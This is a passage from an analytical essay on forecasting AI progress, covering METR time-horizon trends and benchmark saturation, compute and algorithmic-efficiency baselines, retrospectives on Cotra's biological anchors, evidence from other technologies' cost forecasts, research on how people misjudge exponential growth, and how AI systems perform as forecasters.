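Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, but found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. Computers can check answers in programming and mathematics, so these fields suit reinforcement learning, and companies have concentrated on them. A forecaster therefore has less reason to use the faster trend for work that is hard to check.

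The WeirdML result is weak evidence of steady progress because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A change in trend is hard to detect with so little data, as METR's time horizons show. Going from a seven-month doubling time to a four-month one adds 1.3 doublings a year, about twice the standard error of a slope fitted to six models from one year. With only six months of data, the change would be about the size of the standard error. Todd could not have distinguished the two trends with much confidence in early 2025.

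Even a clear bend in a trend may depend on the units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, leading models crossed that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so their time horizons could grow with little extra ability. Each doubling since then has required a larger gain in ability, yet doublings have come faster, so ability may have accelerated more than time horizons have.

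A forecast of task length, though, should depend on whether task length is growing faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR also estimates progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as its historical rate, so the latest slope may soon be out of date as well.

### A plateau fitted to the same data

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons, with an inflection point in June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

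The comparison favours a plateau partly because it measures errors in minutes. Missing GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds by five minutes counts the same as missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by five, although the first error is far larger in relative terms. So the few most recent models largely determine the fit. Measuring errors in the logarithm of the horizon would give the earlier years more weight. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge both limits.

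Their second model has separate curves for basic language ability and for reasoning. Basic ability passes its fastest growth in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026, a year later than in the simple fit. Such disagreements are unsurprising, because it is hard to tell from early data where an S-curve levels off. When a quantity has reached a tenth of its limit, its growth rate is only 10% lower than at the start. That would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to about 7.8 months, a change too small to detect with a dozen noisy measurements.

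The simple S-curve levels off at twice its height in June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates on either side of that date as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, so the limit should be between three and four hours.

| Model | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

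The estimate for Opus 4.5 was above the plateau, though its interval includes values below the plateau. METR had published a first estimate for Opus 4.5 in December, two months before the paper came out, but the paper's data end with the previous model. For Opus 4.6, even the lower end of the interval is above the plateau, as is the estimate from private tasks alone.

That rules out one curve, but growth could still plateau later. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four curve shapes, including one that levels off, fit METR's data equally well. Their forecasts differ by years. For a distant milestone, reaching a time horizon of 125 years, the 95% interval runs from mid-2031 to late 2033 if growth is exponential, and from mid-2028 to early 2032 if it keeps speeding up.

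### When the tasks run out

METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few that the latest models cannot do. To calculate an interval, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of task families, tasks within them, and attempts at each task, then refits the curve. When a model fails only a few of the long tasks, some samples contain hardly any failures, and the fitted curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends up to 66 hours but down only to 5.3. The interval covers about one year of progress at a doubling time of 3.5 months, or about two years at seven months.

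Adding longer tasks to the test suite narrows the interval around an estimate. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 had an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) then announced a larger suite, with 31 tasks lasting at least eight hours instead of 14, and the interval narrowed to 2.7–10.4 hours.

Saturation also gives the analyst's own choices more influence. METR worked out how several reasonable alternatives would change the estimates for recent models.

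| Change to the analysis | Approximate 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Cap human times at eight hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in human times | 8 hours, very uncertain |
| Use other curve shapes | Down to 8 hours |
| Count private tasks only | 7 hours |

Better results can even lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. With no failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Most of the alternatives lower the newest estimates more than the older ones, so the recent trend is probably somewhat less steep than the headline trend.

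In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had not updated the page again by 6 October, according to Metavert. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's newer tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. There may therefore never be a precise result to compare with Cotra's forecast for the end of the year.

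Some analysts now extend the series by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these converted horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own research work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress even at the fast rate.

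A constant gap would change the level of a forecast but not its doubling time. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the converted horizon. He considers the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of them were, no AI could succeed on more than 80%, so the 80% horizon would be a poor measure of progress.

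Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on tasks its own staff do, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. A baseline built from benchmarks can forecast the next benchmark score well, but forecasting how much work AI will take over requires a separate series of results from real work, and those series are still only a few months long.

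## Building a baseline from computing power and cost

Benchmark scores and time horizons measure what AI development has produced. An analyst can also work out what abilities its inputs, mostly money, chips and training methods, should produce. Inputs don't saturate, and companies commit to some of them well in advance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years, so anyone who tracks construction today can estimate much of the computing power companies will have in 2028.

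### From dollars to ability

Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). This total is the training compute, *C*:

*C* = *S* × *P*

Here *S* is what the developer spends on the training run and *P* is price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. If they have cut the number needed by a factor of *A* since some base year, the effective compute is

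*E* = *S* × *P* × *A*

Effective compute, *E*, is the compute that a developer using the base year's algorithms would have needed for the same result. The analyst then converts *E* into an ability, either by fitting past scores to it or by estimating the level *E*\* at which AI reaches some milestone. If *E* starts at *E*₀ and grows by a factor of *g* every year, AI reaches the milestone after ln(*E*\*/*E*₀)/ln *g* years.

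Because the inputs are multiplied together, modest errors in the same direction compound across the inputs as well as over the years. The example below uses trend figures close to recent estimates and a hypothetical forecaster who sets each one 20% too low.

| Input | Trend per year | Forecast per year | Trend after 5 years | Forecast after 5 years | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
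| Spending | 3.5× | 2.8× | 525× | 172× | 3× |
| Price-performance | 1.5× | 1.2× | 7.6× | 2.5× | 3× |
| Algorithms | 3.0× | 2.4× | 243× | 80× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 15.8× | 8.1× | 970,000× | 34,000× | 28× |

A 28-fold miss corresponds to a pace ratio of only 1.3, so effective compute reaches the five-year forecast about 15 months early. With the same error, a milestone forecast to be 30 years away would arrive about seven years early. If the three errors were independent, with some too high and others too low, the typical miss after five years would be about 7-fold.

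### The compute trend since 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI didn't predict how long this would last, but recommended that, as long as the trend continued, people prepare for systems far more capable than those of the time.

Less than two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth could not continue for long. If price-performance improved 1.5-fold a year, costs would have to rise 7.7-fold a year to sustain that growth, and a $10 million training run would become a $35 billion one within four years.

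Growth slowed but remained very fast. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months.

Extending the 2018 trend for five years from 2020 would therefore have overestimated compute by a factor of about 65, a pace ratio of 0.66. But a forecaster who took the slowdown argument to mean a return to Moore's law, with compute doubling every two years, would have underestimated it by a factor of about 550. Metaculus forecasters slightly overestimated how much compute the largest training run would use by early 2023.

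The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made the opposite mistake. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that in 2022 they expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Their forecasts for later years implied that the cost would then double only every 8.4 years. Many had applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Some argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that large companies were cutting back. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run so far was already above the forecast for 2024.

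### Reasons to expect another slowdown

Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, training for longer and buying better chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, using more chips has probably contributed the most since 2018.

Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that they get 1.4 times longer each year and could last a year by around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. Runs of more than a year are unlikely, since a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. If runs stopped getting longer, a fivefold yearly increase in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

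Chip production may become a tighter limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI argues that once the leading companies hold most of the supply, their growth will depend on total production, and that speeding up production would be hard when the industry already invests close to $1 trillion a year.

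Fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 125 in three years, while 2.5-fold growth multiplies it by about 16. A sensible baseline would give some weight to both rates, because nobody knows when the companies will stop gaining share. Carey's argument was sound in 2018 too, and it still left room for about 10,000-fold growth after 2020.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy, presented in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She estimated when a developer would be able to afford the compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

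Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she used several quantities from biology as guides, including the computing power of the human brain, the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, the computation performed by all animals over the course of evolution, and the information in the human genome. She weighted the resulting estimates and combined them into one distribution. GPT-3, then the most advanced model, had taken about 10²³ operations to train, and the middle of her distribution was roughly 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher.

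She then forecast how quickly effective compute would close that gap. The table compares her inputs, as Hadshar lists them, with later measurements.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every 2 to 2.5 years | Doubling about every 7 months |
| Price of compute | Halving every 2.5 years from 2025 | Halving every 1.7 years since 2023 |
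| Compute needed for a fixed ability | Halving every 2 to 3.5 years | Halving about every 8 months |

The $1 billion figure may have been too high. Cotra herself became less confident in it in 2022, after technology shares fell, and in 2023 Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run was still less than a tenth of that amount. But at the measured growth rate, a tenfold gap closes in less than two years, so the error was probably not large.

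Her assumption for the years after 2025 could turn out to be much less accurate. It implies that spending will grow fourfold to sixfold by 2030, while the current trend would multiply it by about 500. Epoch AI expects the trends in compute and cost to continue until then.

Cotra's best-guess inputs gave an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030 and a 46% chance by 2050. Hadshar replaced three of the inputs with the superforecasters' medians, and the chance by 2050 fell to about 20%. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, mainly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow slowly. But they didn't necessarily accept Cotra's method. When asked directly, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, compared with 35% from her model with their inputs.

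### What the retrospectives blame

In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. He is comparing the forecast with current opinion, since the date hasn't arrived, but several of the forecast's inputs can already be checked.

Alexander relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to grade Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, which added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Crox found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of compute but had ignored the growing length of training runs, which made their compute forecasts somewhat low. Their largest error was in algorithms, where they assumed improvement of about 30% a year when the measured rate was about 200%.

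According to Alexander, effective compute was forecast to grow 3.6-fold a year but grew 10.7-fold. The measured figure is the product of 3.6-fold growth in compute and 3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. If the forecast assumed 1.3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency, it implied about 2.8-fold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, underestimating algorithmic progress would then account for about three-quarters of the error, and underestimating compute growth for the rest. Using Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold growth in compute would reduce the algorithmic share to about 60%.

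At 3.6-fold growth a year, crossing the gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years. Correcting only the algorithmic growth rate reduces this to 13 years, and correcting the compute growth rate as well reduces it to 12. Cotra's date was later than this simple calculation suggests, partly because she expected growth to slow. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model's estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

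### Why the algorithmic estimate was so low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which measured how much compute developers needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

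She then lowered that rate to about 30% because she thought researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test like image classification, while progress towards transformative AI would be harder to target. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between her assumption and the measured rate. The other 70% came from the source, so using its figure unchanged would still have left the forecast far too low.

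Faster rates were available at the time. In its summary of the same research, OpenAI reported that translation models needed 61 times less compute after three years, and that a Go-playing system needed eight times less after one. A cautious forecaster could reasonably have preferred seven years of data on images to these short periods. But Alexander says later research found that the rate varies by a factor of about ten depending on the task. Improvement is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and fast on the hardest tasks that AI can do. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, so it was a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

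Treating the rate as a single number also made the forecast too confident. Alexander credits Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with noticing that the model used fixed values for the price of compute and for algorithmic progress. If Cotra had instead treated the yearly algorithmic factor as equally likely to be 1.3, 1.7 or 3, with compute growing 2.8-fold a year, the time needed to cross 12 orders of magnitude would have ranged from 13 to 21 years, and she would have seen that this neglected input deserved more work.

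### What compute buys

A compute forecast can be right while the ability forecast is wrong. If ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, its pace ratio is

*R* = (actual compute growth / forecast compute growth) × (actual gain per tenfold increase / forecast gain per tenfold increase)

with compute growth measured on a logarithmic scale. The second part includes algorithmic progress and anything else that makes a given amount of training compute more useful.

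Since 2024, most of the error has come from the second part, converting compute into ability. According to Epoch AI, its capability index rose by about 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and has risen by 14 a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The long-run trend in training compute has stayed at fivefold growth a year throughout. An analyst who predicted that trend exactly but converted it into ability at the old rate would have had a pace ratio of 2.3 (14 divided by 6).

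Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer questions, which a count of training operations leaves out. Alexander acknowledges this change but doubts that it contributed much to the failure of Cotra's forecast, because it looks small beside 12 orders of magnitude. The extra compute matters far more for forecasting next year's scores.

The level of compute needed for transformative AI remains untested. Alexander thinks Cotra's anchors fit reasonably well with AI progress since 2020, but he calls part of that judgement subjective. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, he repeated a weakness pointed out by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that AI in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Most of those comparisons would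 have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they were weak evidence of how good AI algorithms were in 2020.

An error in this threshold shifts the forecast date less when growth is faster. A tenfold error shifts it by 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and by about one year at 10.7-fold. Sarma and colleagues conclude that compute trends are informative because they follow from hardware economics and investment, but that independent researchers have done too little to test the models built on them.

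### Evidence from other technologies

Researchers have tested trend extrapolation much more thoroughly on the costs of other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, a paper published in a journal the following year, used historical data on 53 of them. They assumed a general form of Moore's law, in which the logarithm of cost changes by an average amount each year plus a random shock:

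*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and *n* is the shock, with standard deviation *K*. A forecaster estimates μ from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the standard error of the forecast is about

*K*√(τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the error in the estimated slope, whose effect grows with every year of extrapolation. With five past changes, the standard error is 1.1*K* after one year, 3.2*K* after five and 5.5*K* after ten. Shocks that tend to persist from year to year make these standard errors larger. When Farmer and Lafond backtested their full version, errors from very different technologies followed the same distribution after rescaling.

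The simple formula gives a rough interval for AI training compute. With Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold growth a year, uncertainty in the slope alone amounts to a factor of about 2.8 either way after five years. Adding future shocks, and assuming about six years of past data, widens this to a factor of about 4.5. The central forecast of 3,100-fold growth then has a 90% range of roughly 700-fold to 14,000-fold. But if growth immediately fell to 2.5-fold a year, compute would rise only about 100-fold, which is below that range. A range based on past variation is therefore too narrow when there is a specific reason to expect the trend to change.

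Using a different type of trend may not improve forecasts much. The main alternative to Moore's law is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. An earlier comparison quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019) found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecast errors were usually in the same direction and similar in size, so averaging the forecasts would remove little of the error.

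In 2021, Meng and colleagues compared such fitted trends with expert judgement. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the fitted models forecast energy technology costs better than the experts did. Meng and colleagues also found that both approaches underestimated progress in almost every case. The models couldn't account for the policies and market growth that pushed costs down faster than before. *Clean technology cost projections* describes many recent projections as still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

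This is good evidence for fitting a trend before asking experts, and it also suggests that the trend itself may be too low. It applies most directly to the price of AI compute, because the studies also covered technology costs. But that price accounts for only about 15% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Price-performance has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023, while spending has grown 3.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold.

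Spending depends on investors and company budgets, which can change much faster than manufacturing costs. Algorithmic progress is even harder to extrapolate, because researchers can measure it only after a new model matches an old one with less compute. Neither has a long record of tested forecasts like the one for solar panels.

Where data are scarce, experts may still be useful if they rate a technology's characteristics instead of forecasting its costs. In a 2024 study of energy technologies, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex each component was and how much customisation it needed, then used past technologies with similar ratings to estimate how quickly costs would fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs.

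## Asking people for better forecasts

A fitted baseline still depends on judgement, because someone has to choose which years to fit and decide whether the trend will last. Psychologists have tested several ways of getting better numerical judgements from people, some as simple as rewording a question. Most of their experiments used students as participants or asked about epidemics or abstract graphs, so the results may not apply to AI forecasts.

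### Doubling times and dates

The Swiss students who guessed 15,000 cases when the true answer was about a million were one of four groups in Schonger and Sele's *How to better communicate exponential growth of infectious diseases*. The researchers randomly assigned 459 students in non-technical subjects to different wordings of the same imaginary outbreak and told them to answer by intuition, without a calculator. Two groups read about growth as a daily percentage (26%, or 9% with public-health measures), and two read about it as a doubling time (three days, or eight with the measures). In each pair, one group estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and the other estimated how long the outbreak would take to reach a million cases.

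The table gives each group's median answer, followed by the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it.

| Question | Correct answer | Told the growth rate | Told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | About 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | About 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
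| Cases avoided by slowing growth | About 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days to a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

At the fast rate, cases double ten times in 30 days. The median answer implied about four doublings among students who read a percentage, and about eight among those who read a doubling time. Asking for a length of time helped even more. When students read a doubling time and were asked for a length of time, the median answer was right on all three questions.

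Part of the improvement comes from measuring errors in days instead of cases. A student who assumes half the true growth rate on a logarithmic scale will underestimate the number of cases after 30 days by a factor of 32, but will overestimate the time to reach a million cases by only a factor of two. The change of units can't explain all of the improvement, though, because the share of students who erred in the usual direction also fell.

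The students knew the growth rate and could assume it would continue. People forecasting AI have to estimate the rate themselves, and they can use a spreadsheet for the arithmetic. Better wording would therefore do little to help an AI Digest respondent who did the arithmetic correctly but assumed too low a growth rate for revenue.

The nearest comparison on AI questions comes from Grace's surveys. Researchers who were asked to name the year for a given probability expected machines to outperform people much sooner than those who were asked for the probability by a given year. Nobody can yet say which group's forecasts were more accurate.

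Knowing about the bias seems to do little to prevent it, since most of the Swiss students who estimated cases at the fast rate expected other people to answer too low but still did so themselves. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to explain the bias to people and reports mixed results. It counts Schonger and Sele's experiment among the failures, but that experiment measured what students already believed and didn't include a warning. The review also cites experiments from 2020 in which warning people helped, as did making them work through intermediate steps.

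### Linear and logarithmic graphs

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which should make it easier to extend. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues found that volunteers who saw epidemics on logarithmic graphs made more accurate predictions than those who saw them on linear graphs.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues found the opposite in *The public do not understand logarithmic graphs used to portray COVID-19*. In 2020 they showed 2,000 US residents the country's COVID-19 death toll, half on a logarithmic graph and half on a linear one. In the logarithmic group, 41% could say which of two weeks had more deaths, compared with 84% in the linear group. Both groups overestimated the following week's deaths, the logarithmic group by 31% on average and the linear group by 17%.

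Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suspected that the earlier studies disagreed because they had set different tasks. They analysed answers from 95 Lithuanian students who saw graphs of invented outbreaks in three countries, drawn on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. On questions about what the graph showed, between 86% and 95% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 42% to 54% of the logarithmic group. But when students had to predict which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% of the logarithmic group were right, compared with 60% of the linear group. When students had to predict the number of cases about three days after the data ended, the linear group guessed too low and the logarithmic group guessed too high.

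All these results are consistent with logarithmic graphs raising people's forecasts. This improves accuracy if growth continues and people would otherwise have guessed too low, but reduces it if growth is slowing, as it was in the American death toll. Romano and colleagues suggest that the large number at the top of a logarithmic axis acts as an anchor.

A better graph design may help. In *An extended logarithmic visualization improves forecasting accuracy for exponentially growing numbers*, Engler, Hutzler and Hawelka (2025) moved the vertical axis to the right-hand side of the graph. People forecast more accurately with this graph than with a linear or ordinary logarithmic one, though they still had some difficulty.

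None of these experiments used AI data. Organisers of AI surveys could reasonably show both kinds of graph and print the value beside each point, so that respondents don't have to read numbers off an unfamiliar axis. For benchmark scores, the equivalent of a logarithmic graph uses a log-odds axis labelled in percentages, which would stop early gains from looking negligible.

### Forecasting the furthest date first

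People usually forecast next year, then the year after, and so on. Each forecast becomes the starting point for the next, so a small shortfall can grow. In the doctoral thesis *Judgmental Forecasting from Graphs and from Experience*, Theochari (2013) tested whether forecasting the last date first would prevent this.

In her first experiment, 120 London students each saw graphs with 35 past points and forecast the next five. Half worked forwards from the nearest point. The others forecast the fifth point first, then filled in the rest.

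| Series | True slope | Nearest point first | Furthest point first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Falling part of a wave | −20.5 | −2.1 | −13.6 |

Starting with the furthest point removed almost all of the trend damping on the straight line. Students also disagreed less about the slope, which Theochari had expected because filling in a gap leaves less room for variation than extending a line. She had not expected the damping to shrink. She suggests that students who started with the furthest point thought harder, since they took seven seconds over their first forecast and the others took 4.4.

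A second experiment, with another 120 students, used noisier series. Forecasting the furthest point first still made that forecast more accurate, but the average improvement over all five points of the straight line was no longer quite statistically significant.

This is the most direct evidence in this section against damping, but Theochari did not test exponential series. On those, people underestimate compounding most at the furthest date. Someone who starts with a 2030 forecast that is far too low and then fills in the earlier years could end up with worse forecasts for every year. Asking for the furthest date first is safer on a logarithmic scale or alongside a question about the growth rate.

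### Training, money and arguments

Most of the superforecasters came from a tournament for the American intelligence services. During it, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock and their colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. The training improved their accuracy by roughly a tenth. But the questions were about geopolitics, and a central lesson was to start from how often similar events had happened before. This helps little with unprecedented events, such as an AI's first gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

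Training in forecasting growth may be more relevant. After a first round of questions, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed the students two slides on how to read their graph, then repeated the questions. The correct forecast for the last question was 640 cases. In the linear group, the average answer rose from 282 to 406 among language students and from 414 to 615 among computer-science students. However, everyone saw the slides, so some of the gain may have come from having a second try.

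Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to look up the latest results, but it doesn't help them know which trend will continue. Harvey and Reimers's participants still damped trends when they could earn bonuses. Hypermind's forecasters competed for cash and badly underestimated the first MATH score, while AI Digest's respondents, with no prize money, were almost exactly right on FrontierMath. Those two contests also differed in their questions, dates and participants, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of money.

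The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included an exchange of arguments on AI questions. Superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts between rounds, but they also had more time to notice Google's Minerva result, so the news may have improved their forecasts as much as the debate did. Arguments should help most when one participant knows something that others don't. If everyone has seen the same chart and expects the trend to flatten, a discussion could just make them more confident.

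### What pooling can and cannot remove

Taking the median of many forecasts was among the most reliable improvements in that tournament, but it leaves a shared bias in place. It also helps less when forecasters' other errors are correlated. Suppose each forecaster's errors have variance σ² and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The average of *n* forecasts then has an error variance of

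σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term disappears and ρσ² remains. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million forecasters can only halve the variance.

Revenue forecasts show how a shared bias can remain after averaging. Suppose everyone starts from the outdated figure on the AI Digest form, which was too low by a factor of 1.36, and individual forecasts scatter by a factor of two either way. Averaging 100 independent forecasts on a logarithmic scale reduces the scatter to a factor of about 1.07. The average is still too low by a factor of 1.36, and the small scatter makes it look more reliable than it is.

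Adding weak forecasters can also make a pool worse. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared teams of AI systems with ten professional forecasters. The best single system scored 4.5 points per question below the professionals, and teams of two to ten systems scored about two points below. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse than the smaller teams.

Some organisers go one step further and push a pooled probability towards 0% or 100%. To see why this can help, suppose two people each start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that makes an event three times as likely relative to its not happening. Both say 75%, and so does their average. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by nine and say 90%. A common correction raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

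*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*a*

The correction moves a probability away from 50% in whichever direction it already leans. If a group gives an event less than a 50% chance and the event happens, the correction makes the miss worse. With *a* = 2, the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad medal becomes 0.06%. AI Digest respondents gave chances of 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise each of its three risk ratings, which the same correction changes to 69%, 78% and 16%. All three ratings rose, so the correction would have increased the average Brier penalty from 0.26 to 0.29. Three questions are too few to judge the method.

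When people forecast a quantity, the correction can't fix a median that is too low. The median is the value that the group gives a 50% chance of exceeding. A 50% chance is odds of 1, which stay at 1 when raised to any power, so the median stays the same and the interval around it narrows. Forecasters who were too low would still be too low, but more confident. If the group gave revenue a 10% chance of passing $30 billion, for example, the correction would reduce that to about 1%.

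### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on general questions. These systems can also answer thousands of questions cheaply. They would be especially useful for forecasting AI progress if they didn't share people's tendency to underestimate it, but the evidence so far is mixed on whether they do.

When researchers describe an advance in words and ask for a date, AI systems tend to give dates that are too late. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 scientific advances, about a quarter of them in AI, and asked six models when each would become public (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*). For events after each model's training data ended, the median answer was four months to more than two years too late, depending on the model.

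But the collection contains only advances that happened, which makes even an unbiased forecaster seem to predict advances too late. Suppose an advance is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four years, so a good median forecast is two years. If researchers then collect only the advances that arrived in the first year, that forecast will be 18 months too late on average.

A question about the future avoids this problem, and Wu and colleagues give one about AI. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the computer-use benchmark, was 79.6%, and they asked models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This is a single example, but it fits the wider pattern of forecasting dates that are too late.

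People and GPT-4o also dated 100 AI advances using the same background material. People were more accurate, scoring 0.65 to GPT-4o's 0.54, which is equivalent to being off by about four months every time rather than six. GPT-4o was an old model by then, and some people may have remembered the events despite instructions to skip any they recognised. The scores also don't separate early answers from late ones.

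Given only numbers, the strongest models make the opposite mistake. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) showed AI models the rising part of simulated epidemics and asked for forecasts beyond the point where an intervention reversed the growth. More capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. On straight-line series that crashed similarly, more capable models did better (+0.61). In the epidemics, the more capable models had detected the exponential growth and extended it further, mainly by raising the top of their forecast range.

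The researchers had chosen series that were certain to turn, but they found the same pattern in 1,339 real measles outbreaks not selected for sharp reversals. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead and worse 16 to 20 weeks ahead. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the late 1980s. It wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its median forecasts followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

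Yes-or-no questions can hide this weakness. In a simulated strategy game, more capable models gave better probabilities for long-range events but worse forecasts of the underlying quantities. An AI system's rank on a leaderboard of yes-or-no questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it will forecast quantities such as next year's revenue or time horizon.

Merrill and colleagues did not test any time series on AI progress. Their results suggest that an AI given METR's time horizons as plain numbers would be less likely than a person to forecast less growth than the trend implies, but more likely to miss a plateau. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues showed that AI systems are less prone than people to underestimating AI progress.

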